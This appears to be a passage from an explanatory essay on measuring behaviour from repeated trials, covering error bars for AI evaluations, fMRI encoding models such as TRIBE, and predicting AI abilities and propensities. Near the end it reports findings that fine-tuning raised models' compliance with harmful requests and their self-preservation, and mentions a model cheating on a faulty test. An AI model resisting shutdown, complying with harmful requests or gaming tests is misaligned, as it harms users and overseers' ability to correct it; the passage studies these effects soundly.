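Testers usually have one set of weights and a limited budget, so they have to choose between the first two kinds of repetition. A rerun gives the same model the same input again from the same starting state. People can't be rerun, as Wang points out, because they can't completely forget their previous thoughts. A tester can easily rerun a model thousands of times and still learn little about how it handles new situations.

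Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the mathematics. Suppose a tester draws N items independently from a large population of possible items and runs each one R times. The uncertainty in the average score is then:

Var(mean) = item variance / N + rerun variance / (N·R)

The item variance measures how much the model's true success rate differs from item to item. The rerun variance measures how much its score on a single item differs from run to run, averaged over items. The formula has the same form as the one for brain scans, with items in place of people and reruns in place of minutes. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding reruns reduces only the rerun term.

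Suppose an invented pass-or-fail test has an item variance of 0.04 and a rerun variance of 0.16. These numbers fit a model whose average pass rate is about 72 per cent and whose success rate on each item typically differs from that average by 20 percentage points. The standard error, the square root of Var(mean), shows how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one.

| Items | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
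|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 |

Running 50 items 100 times each, instead of once, cuts the standard error by just over half. Running 500 items once each cuts it further, with a tenth of the calls to the model. No number of reruns of the original 50 items would bring the standard error below 0.028, because those items might happen to be easier or harder than most. Reruns measure the model's behaviour in one situation precisely, but the tester needs new items to learn about new situations. Even with new items, the formula covers only the population they were drawn from, so 500 questions about dogs give no error bar for a question about wombats.

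Miller advises against adding reruns once rerun variance / R is much smaller than the item variance. In this example the two are equal at four runs, so there is little to gain beyond ten or twenty. But a lifelike item may take days to build, just as each new volunteer takes time to recruit, so a moderate number of reruns can still be worthwhile.

Some testers avoid reruns by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer. Miller advises against this unless the model will run at that temperature in practice. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance rounds to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The answers vary less between runs, but that variation has become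 variation between items, which reruns can't reduce.

### When items are related

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but many tests contain several questions about the same passage, or one question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. For the reading test DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary figure of 0.44, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Likewise, a tester who wants to generalise to new item families needs many families, not just many items.

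Reruns of one item are an extreme case of related data. A tester who treated the 5,000 answers from 50 items as 5,000 independent items would report a standard error of 0.006 instead of 0.029. *evalci* (2026), a software package, helps testers avoid this mistake by grouping repeated answers to the same item. The methods it implements are decades old, but many published evaluations still leave them out.

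An error bar also has to match the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of items adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the first term of the formula disappears. The 5,000 answers in the example then give a standard error of about 0.006, which is correct for those 50 items but far too small for a claim about the situations they are supposed to represent.

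### What many reruns of one prompt can show

Sometimes the question is about one situation. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose treating each response as one draw from a probability distribution. They fix the prompt and settings, run the prompt many times in fresh sessions, group answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. Then they change the prompt and measure how much the distribution changes.

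In one experiment, they asked Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite for the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. At the lowest temperature, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 per cent of runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10. When the user was American, the shares became 36 and 64 per cent. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure such changes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

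½ × (|0.90 − 0.36| + |0.10 − 0.64|) = 0.54

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

The 90 per cent figure comes from a prompt that allowed only one album and no explanation. When the researchers let the model answer freely, it usually wrote a ranked list with *The Dark Side of the Moon* third or fourth. Running the first prompt thousands more times would not have revealed that this seemingly stable preference depended on the prompt.

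How the model received information also mattered. When the user mentioned disliking *The Dark Side of the Moon* in one message and asked the question in the next, the model still occasionally recommended it. When both were in a single message, it never did in 300 runs. A test that delivers information differently from the real product may therefore measure the wrong behaviour, however many runs it includes.

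Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that no single number of runs suits every case. When they increased the runs from 50 to 300 at the highest temperature, the original question produced no new albums, but the version in which the user disliked the favourite went from 7 different albums to 11. The four new albums were all rare, so 50 runs had been enough to show the main pattern but not the full range of answers. They also warn against assuming that a result for one model holds for a similar one.

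### When are many reruns needed?

Reruns are especially useful for comparing two models on the same items. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the item variance cancels out when a tester subtracts one score from the other. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after this subtraction, rerun noise was typically larger than item noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each pass about half must differ by around 11 percentage points for a simple comparison to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over reruns reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A developer can use the same method to test whether an update has made a model more likely to break rules.

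Detecting rare harmful acts also takes many runs. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs of a prompt, the chance of seeing it is only 5 per cent in 50 runs and 26 per cent in 300. It takes about 3,000 runs to reach 95 per cent. Even if 300 runs produce no harmful act, the true rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. Such rates matter when many people send the same prompt. If a million users send it, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures.

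Whether to run one prompt 3,000 times or 3,000 different prompts once each depends on how the risk is spread across situations. One model might act harmfully once in 1,000 runs whatever the situation. Another might act harmfully every time in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the rest. Their overall rates are the same, but running a single ordinary prompt 3,000 times would probably expose the first model and almost certainly miss the second. Running 3,000 different prompts once each has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing either.

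A single harmful answer does not show which kind of model it came from, so the tester should rerun the prompt that produced it. If the model acts harmfully in most of 20 fresh runs, something about that situation triggers the behaviour. If it doesn't act harmfully in any of them, the risk in that situation is probably low, and similar risks may exist in many others. To estimate the rate for that prompt, the tester should count only the fresh runs, because the prompt was chosen for its original harmful answer.

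## How well can brain responses to unseen material be predicted, and what do the predictions rest on?

Deep sampling gives researchers enough data to fit an encoding model to one person's brain responses and test it on new material. In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) built such models from fMRI recordings of nine people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. Each word appeared alone for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covered four words.

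To turn the text into numbers, the researchers fed the chapter to ELMo, an early language model, and recorded its representation of the text at each word as a list of 512 numbers. They averaged these lists over the four words in each image. Because the blood's response to a word peaks about six seconds later, they predicted each image from the averaged lists for the previous four images, which makes 2,048 numbers, or features.

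The second step is regression, which gives each feature a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recorded signal. Each voxel gets its own weights. The chapter has only 5,176 words, which makes fewer than 1,300 images. With more weights than images, an ordinary regression could reproduce the recorded signal perfectly, noise included, and would then predict new images badly. Toneva and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For each voxel, it finds the weights w that minimise

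‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the voxel's recorded signal, with one value per image, and Z is a table of the features for each image, so Zw is the prediction. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature z, the solution is w = Σzy / (Σz² + λ). If Σzy is 50 and Σz² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100. A larger λ generally shrinks the weights, whether they reflect real or accidental relationships in the data. The researchers chose λ for each voxel by trying different values within the training data.

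Finally, Toneva and colleagues tested the model. The chapter took four scanning runs, so they fitted the weights on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until each run had served as the test. They discarded ten seconds of data between the training and test runs. A voxel's score is the correlation between its predicted and recorded signals, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. Correlation ignores the overall size of the changes, so a model that predicts changes twice as large as the real ones can still score 1.

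### The Algonauts contest

Each test run came from the same chapter as the training runs, so this was a within-distribution test. The Algonauts 2025 contest went beyond this kind of test. Gifford and colleagues gave the teams recordings from four of the Courtois participants, with the brain divided into 1,000 regions. The training data covered about 65 hours per person, 55 from the first six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and ten from three feature films and a nature documentary.

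For six months, teams could test their models as often as they liked on the seventh season of *Friends*. The organisers then released six new films, two hours of material in total, and gave the teams a week and at most ten attempts to predict the withheld brain responses. Only this out-of-distribution test decided the winner. Gifford and colleagues argue that it is the stricter check on a model and can separate models that score similarly on familiar material.

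TRIBE, a model from Meta, came first among 263 teams. Three existing AI networks process a film's dialogue, soundtrack and picture separately, each producing features twice a second (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025, *TRIBE*). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the features over time, and a final layer specific to each person turns the result into predicted responses. The winning entry was a weighted average of 1,000 versions of the model.

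| Material | TRIBE's average correlation |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.1924 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1886 |
| Charlie Chaplin | 0.1686 |
| Average of the six films | 0.2146 |

The contest did not adjust these correlations for noise. In a separate analysis, d'Ascoli and colleagues used two films that the participants had watched twice to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach. On average, TRIBE's correlation was 54 per cent of this ceiling. They describe this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the share is closer to 29 per cent.

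Because the scores are raw, some of TRIBE's fall from 0.32 to 0.21 may be due to the films. If people respond less consistently to a silent comedy than to a sitcom, no model could predict their responses to the comedy as well. The organisers' simple linear model faced the same noise, and its score fell from 0.20 to 0.09, a loss of more than half, while TRIBE lost about a third. If noise were the only reason, both should have lost roughly the same proportion, so the simple model must have generalised worse than TRIBE.

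The differences between individual films are harder to interpret. TRIBE did rather badly on *Planet Earth*, although its training data included another nature documentary. Its predictions for *Planet Earth* were worst for the person whose responses it predicted best overall. Some of this may be chance, because the recordings average only 20 minutes per film.

It is also unclear how new the films were. They were new to the part of TRIBE trained on brain recordings, but the network that processed the dialogue was a version of Meta's language model Llama, whose training data may well have included text about *Pulp Fiction*. Some of the participants may also have seen the film before.

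### What made the winner win?

*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) gives good reasons not to infer from TRIBE's victory that the brain combines information as a transformer does. The top five scores were within 0.01 of one another. The third-placed team used a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence step by step. Scotti and Tripathy's own team came fourth, scoring 0.2085 with a model whose trained part contained only linear operations. The second- and fourth-placed teams each had a better version that missed the deadline, and both had improved their models by finding a better way to average many of them. Scotti and Tripathy think that averaging also explains TRIBE's win.

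d'Ascoli and colleagues did find that TRIBE needed its transformer. When they removed it, the score on held-out training material fell from 0.31 to 0.23. But removing a part from a system designed around it shows how much that system depends on the part, and a different system may do the same job another way. Scotti and Tripathy's team, for example, gave the networks that supplied their features 20-second clips, so those networks had already combined information over time.

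The teams agreed that a model needs features for several senses. TRIBE scored 0.22 with text features alone, 0.24 with sound alone and 0.25 with video alone. It scored 0.30 with text and video together, and 0.31 with all three. The gain from combining features was largest in areas that other research links with combining the senses, such as the prefrontal cortex. In the primary visual cortex, however, the video-only version did better than the full model.

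This supports Herholz and colleagues' case for multimodal material, since a contest with silent pictures could not have revealed it. But predicting a region's response better from two senses does not prove that the region combines them. Each of the 1,000 regions contains many voxels. If some respond only to sound and others only to pictures, a model with both kinds of feature will predict the region's average better, even though nothing in the region combines the two.

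### Predicting people the model has never met

TRIBE could predict brain responses only for the four people whose recordings it was trained on. Its successor, TRIBE v2, is also meant to predict responses in new people. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people, each recorded at length while watching films and short clips or listening to stories. They then tested it on 695 other people from four studies that had recorded each person only briefly.

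During training, a single shared layer replaced the person-specific layer 10 per cent of the time. The shared layer therefore had to learn what different brains have in common, and it can predict a typical response without any data from the person or group concerned.

D'Ascoli and colleagues calculated how closely the model's predictions matched the average response of each new group, and compared this with how closely each member's own scan matched the average of the others. In every dataset, the predictions were closer to the average than most individual scans were. In the Human Connectome Project, which had the clearest recordings, the predictions' correlation with the group average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median person.

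A model can predict a group's average response better than one person's scan does, mostly because a single scan is so noisy. Suppose that a film causes exactly the same response in everyone, but that this response makes up only 4 per cent of the variation in any one scan. A person's scan will then have a correlation of 0.2 with the average of a very large group, because 0.2 squared is 0.04. Noise is the only reason the correlation is below 1. The model's prediction contains no scanner noise, so it can easily have a higher correlation with the group average than the person's scan has. A model with a correlation of 0.4 would still capture only 16 per cent of the variation in the group's response.

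The comparison does show that a researcher planning a study could get a better first idea of the group's response from TRIBE v2 than from scanning one volunteer. To model a particular person, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 further on at most an hour of that person's data. It then did two to four times as well as a linear model fitted to that person alone. This fits the expectation of Naselaris and colleagues that modelling further people would need little data.

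### From films back to simple experiments

Models built in controlled experiments have often explained little about brain activity during films. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the reverse by giving TRIBE v2, a model built on naturalistic material, the stimuli from classic experiments, such as pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters shown for one second each. The model predicted activity in the areas known to respond most strongly to each category. It also predicted more activity on the left side of the brain for whole sentences than for lists of words.

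These are among the most reliable results in brain imaging, which makes them a fairly easy test. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested TRIBE v2 on a less famous experiment, in which people had looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts in colour and in greyscale. The model correctly predicted the direction of 11 of the 14 reported effects. Guessing would get at least 11 right about 3 per cent of the time if the effects were independent, but effects from a single study usually aren't, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The successes were mostly in visual areas.

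A model that predicts brain activity does not necessarily predict behaviour. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026) tested whether TRIBE could identify the moments that viewers of online videos replay. The overall strength of the predicted response across the cortex during the first minute of each video did not predict the replays. A measure based on particular brain areas might do better, but d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves call it a fundamental limitation that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer.

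### Does accuracy level off with more data?

d'Ascoli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TRIBE's accuracy rose with the number of recording sessions and had "not reached a plateau". Scotti and Tripathy looked at the same result and called the trend "sub-linear and plateauing". For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues again reported an increase "without any plateau", and described it as log-linear.

These descriptions are less contradictory than they seem. In a log-linear trend, every doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. Suppose a model scores 0.22 after 10 hours of recordings per person and gains 0.03 with each doubling. It will score 0.25 after 20 hours, 0.28 after 40 and 0.31 after 80. Plotted against hours, this curve flattens, because the last 40 hours add only as much as the first extra 10 did, but it becomes a straight line if each step along the horizontal axis is a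 doubling.

For someone planning a study, how much more data the next improvement requires matters more than what the curve is called. In this example, raising the score by another 0.03 would take 80 more hours from each person, and the 0.03 after that would take another 160. The noise ceiling limits the score however much training data there is, so the trend must level off eventually, but nobody has enough data yet to show where. Better features or cleaner recordings may improve the score with less effort than more hours in the scanner.

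### Subtracting a rival explanation

A model's score depends on everything in its features that correlates with the brain's response, including things of no interest to the researcher. d'Ascoli and colleagues found an example while building TRIBE v2. The fMRI signal often drifts slowly over a session, and a model that takes in a long stretch of film at once can learn to predict the drift. This raised scores in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Removing the drift from TRIBE v2's data lowered its scores considerably. The contest data had not been corrected for drift, so the contest scores may have been raised too, although d'Ascoli and colleagues noticed the problem mainly in two other datasets.

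Drift is easy to remove once someone has thought of it. Toneva and colleagues had a harder problem, because what they wanted to study and the rival explanation were parts of the same representation. They wanted to know which brain areas hold the meaning of a phrase beyond the meanings of its words. For example, people who read "Mary finished the apple" understand that Mary ate it, although no word mentions eating.

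ELMo's representation of the preceding text probably contains some of the words' combined meaning, but it also contains a lot of information about the individual words. Toneva and colleagues could recover information about up to six earlier words from it. If such a representation predicts a brain area's activity, the area may be responding only to single words.

They therefore used a computational control. ELMo also has a fixed representation of each word, which is the same wherever the word occurs. With ridge regression, the researchers predicted the context representation from the fixed representations of 25 consecutive words, then subtracted the prediction:

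remainder = context representation − the part predicted from single words

They then refitted the encoding model with the remainder as its features. They did not have to change the chapter, whereas a traditional experiment would have needed carefully matched sentences for every kind of combined meaning.

The full context representation predicted activity in all eight language and meaning areas that the researchers examined. The remainder clearly predicted activity in only two, the front and back parts of the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. The result for these two areas held when the researchers used GPT-2, a later language model, and when they analysed recordings of six Courtois participants watching the film *Hidden Figures*. In both checks, the remainder also predicted activity in some areas where it had not done so in the first analysis, so its failure to predict activity in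 an area is weak evidence that the area holds no combined meaning.

Eight people had read the same chapter during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce and is much faster than fMRI. The full context representation predicted these recordings well, but surprisingly, the remainder did not predict them at any sensor or time point. Without the subtraction, a researcher could easily have concluded that MEG detects the combined meaning of phrases, even though the prediction depended on information about single words.

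Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain may maintain combined meaning without much synchronised activity, the kind of activity MEG mostly detects. They repeated the analysis with only one further person, so this needs more testing.

The subtraction removes only what a linear formula can predict from the single words. ELMo also transforms words in nonlinear ways, so some information about single words may survive in the remainder. This remainder predicts activity in the temporal lobe, but the researchers can't tell from this which kind of combined meaning is responsible.

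### When the test set gives the answer away

Sometimes the problem is how researchers divide their data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three datasets behind an influential comparison of 43 models by Schrimpf and colleagues. The language model GPT2-XL had predicted brain activity best in that comparison, and in one dataset it seemed to account for all the variance not due to noise. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word.

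In that dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. The earlier analysis had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test data, so a model could be trained on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. Images taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, because the fMRI signal changes slowly. A model could therefore do well on the third sentence just by identifying which passage it belongs to.

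Feghhi and colleagues tested how well this alone can predict brain activity, using a model that contains no information about language. Its features for neighbouring sentences in a passage are similar, and its features for sentences from different passages have nothing in common. With shuffled data, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It also accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63 per cent in the second.

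When the researchers shuffled sentences between the training and test data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain responses best. When they instead kept all the sentences of a passage in the same set, the middle layers predicted best. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second. Anyone who had used the shuffled scores to decide which layers are most like the brain would have picked the wrong ones.

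Keeping the passages together solved that problem, but the remaining scores had simpler explanations. Feghhi and colleagues found that an untrained copy of GPT2-XL, with random weights, predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for practically everything it explained. Some researchers had taken the success of untrained models as a sign that the transformer design is naturally brain-like. For the trained model, these two features and a fixed representation of each word accounted for 81 per cent of what it explained in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second. GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in the brain data.

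The more sophisticated parts of GPT2-XL may still contribute something, because adding the model to the simpler features improved the predictions slightly. Feghhi and colleagues also point out that they did not analyse any dataset with a lot of data per person, where complex features might have a bigger advantage. The contest and the study by Toneva and colleagues avoided the shuffling problem by holding out whole films, episodes or runs. But even a test without this problem can reward a model for tracking something as simple as sentence length.

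### A very strict test

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) combined several controls into a procedure called L-PACT. To pass, a comparison between a language model and a set of brain recordings has to meet four main requirements:

1. The model's features must predict held-out recordings better than simple timing and word features do, and better than the best of a range of controls. The controls include random numbers that change as smoothly as the real features, the real features shifted in time, and features from text with scrambled word order.
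2. The pattern of the model's relations to different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern found between brains, or between recordings of the same brain.
3. Removing one type of information from the model, such as how unexpected each word is, must harm the prediction of the matching brain signals more than that of others.
4. The model's score must come reasonably close to the level of agreement between brain recordings.

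In each of the 146 final comparisons, a control did at least as well as the language model, so none passed. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 predictive comparisons beat the simple features if we ignore the stricter controls.

A test that nothing passes could be broken, so Jia also ran positive controls, which are checks on cases that should pass. The procedure detected the start of words and the loudness of speech in brain recordings. A brain recording used in place of the language model passed the second requirement against another recording in one of two datasets. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four requirements.

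These checks are reassuring, but no real brain recording has passed the whole procedure, because Jia did not test the recordings that stood in for a model against the first and third requirements. We therefore don't know whether even a second brain could pass. Jia acknowledges that the controls can absorb genuine language-related activity, and that missing one requirement makes a comparison fail altogether.

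The results are also narrow in scope. Jia tested six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from a single MEG dataset, which was poorly suited to detecting the combined meaning of phrases if Toneva and colleagues are right that MEG misses it. The language model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons. Most of the models in this analysis were failing to predict the brain, so we can't infer much from it about encoding models that predict well, such as TRIBE. Jia appropriately concludes only that a favourable prediction score is not enough to show that a model is organised like a brain, and that these data contain no stronger evidence.

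### Why prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism

A feature can predict a brain response because it causes the response, because it happens to accompany the cause, or because the feature and the response follow the same slow drift. Good prediction therefore does not show that a model and a brain work in the same way.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain areas while people listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. But the layers that predicted best were not the ones we would expect if the match came from predicting the next word or from compressing information. A simpler possibility is that both language models and brains represent what words mean, and that similar meanings lead to similar responses in each. They could still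 process sentences quite differently.

Prediction is still useful for testing theories. Gifford and colleagues point out that an adequate explanation should produce successful predictions, so failing to predict good data counts against a theory. Comparing successful models can also suggest ideas about how the brain works. And researchers can easily run thousands of pictures or sentences through a model like TRIBE v2, then test the most interesting ones on people.

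One of the contest's best-scoring models made its predictions in a way that a brain can't. Scotti and Tripathy report that the second-placed team slightly improved its score by letting its model use later moments of a film to predict the response to the current one, although viewers at that point could only guess what would happen next.

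## Can an AI model's behaviour in new situations be predicted from its behaviour elsewhere?

Researchers have built rough counterparts of encoding models for AI. These predict how an AI model will handle a new task from the task's features and the model's results on other tasks. The best of these predict ability, meaning what a model can do. Propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is harder to predict. Knowing that a model can either report a faulty test or cheat on it doesn't tell us which it will do.

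### Matching abilities to demands

A model's average score on a benchmark is little help in predicting whether it will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, for example, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method called ADeLe to predict success on individual questions (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026).

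The method first rates each question on 18 demands, using a separate rubric to score each demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people.

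Next, the researchers ran 15 models on all the questions and estimated each model's ability on each of the 18 scales. Most questions make several demands at once, so for each scale they used only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))

Here k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, that chance is 50 per cent. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it would answer about half of the questions with a demand of 4.3 correctly. It answered 62 per cent of all the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

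In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man. The question is rated 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A rating of 5 means, roughly, that you would need 100,000 people to be 95 per cent sure that one of them could meet the demand.

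Suppose a model has abilities of 4.5 in applied sciences, 4.3 in natural sciences and 5 in logical reasoning, and k is 1.5 on each scale. The formula gives it a 32 per cent chance of meeting the applied-science demand, 61 per cent for natural science and 95 per cent for logical reasoning. The model will probably fail, most likely because it lacks the applied knowledge. If the prompt supplied enough of that knowledge to lower the applied-science demand to 3, the chance of meeting it would rise to 90 per cent, and a lack of natural-science knowledge would become the most likely cause of failure.

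Multiplying the three chances would be a mistake, because the questions used to draw each curve were also difficult in other ways. To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model, which is a program that averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the applied-science rating is above 4. The forest turns a question's 19 numbers into one probability of success.

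The researchers tested these predictions on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training data. They also built two rival predictors. One used an average of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to read the question and predict success.

The first number in each cell below is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The second number is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives each question in a group a 70 per cent chance of success and the model gets 65 per cent of them right, the gap is 5 points. Both numbers are averages over the 15 models, with more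 weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839; 1.1 points | 0.810; 2.2 points | 0.747; 3.7 points |
| Word embeddings | 0.805; 3.2 points | 0.740; 4.7 points | 0.480; 11.4 points |
| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840; 4.3 points | 0.788; 7.5 points | 0.692; 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings' ranking became better than the model's as the material became less familiar, and the ratings were better calibrated throughout. The embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. They mostly capture a question's topic, and the relationship between topic and success may reverse from one benchmark to another.

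Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This probably overstates the result, because in the 2025 version 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and it falls to 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88 per cent of predictions are correct.

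Some of the method's success has little to do with thinking skills. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report fairly good predictions from just three of the numbers: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. This resembles the finding that sentence length and position accounted for much of what a language model seemed to explain about the brain. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will succeed can use any feature that works, so this matters more to someone who wants to know why the model failed.

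The predictions also got worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which had the highest accuracy of the 15, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on new material mainly because the 20 benchmarks cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also say there were too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Today's leading models are far more capable than o1, so they would need harder questions and a longer scale. All the questions are text with answers a computer can mark, and only about 300 were useful for measuring how well a model understands other minds. The new benchmarks in this study are also written exams, so moving to them is a much smaller change than moving from exams to a week of office work.

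### When one tendency changes, what else changes?

Developers often train a model to change one aspect of its behaviour and hope that the rest stays the same. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* with 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and caring about animals. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before post-training) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

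They strengthened one trait at a time in up to four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-luna, then scored the changed model's answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. Hunter and colleagues call the change in a trait they had not targeted "spillover":

spillover from A to B = (score on B after strengthening A) − (score on B before)

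Before subtracting, they convert each judge's score s to the logarithm of (s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s), average over the test questions, and divide by the trait's standard deviation. The conversion gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 10 to 20 becomes 0.79 before the division, while a rise from 50 to 60 becomes 0.40. This suits harmful traits, where the difference between almost never and occasionally can matter a great deal.

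The average spillover was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. Some of it was unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order of the effects matched the actual order exactly and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

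| Predictor of fine-tuning spillover | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral material | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
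| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Claude could read the definitions, test questions and scoring rules for all 24 traits, but saw no results. The researchers also gave it various theories of how training generalises, but none clearly did better than its own judgement. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means Claude would correctly pick the larger of two effects about 62 per cent of the time. The best predictor would be right about 76 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

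The comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage because it made one set of forecasts for all three models, while the best predictors used measurements. Still, the average spillover from other traits predicted the changes better than Claude did, without using any information about which trait the researchers had trained. Much of the change was therefore a general drift that followed almost any fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88), so fine-tuning may partly undo the effects of post-training.

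To predict behaviour from the correlation of 0.71, a developer first has to carry out the same training on another model, which may be worthwhile if that model is much cheaper to train. The correlation may also come partly from the examples, since every model learned from the same ones and Hunter and colleagues concede that these never express one trait alone. If the examples of cooperation were also unusually compliant, every model would learn compliance too. Fine-tuning the models on separately written examples would show how much of the agreement comes from the examples. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so they can't separate the effect of a trait from chance differences between training runs.

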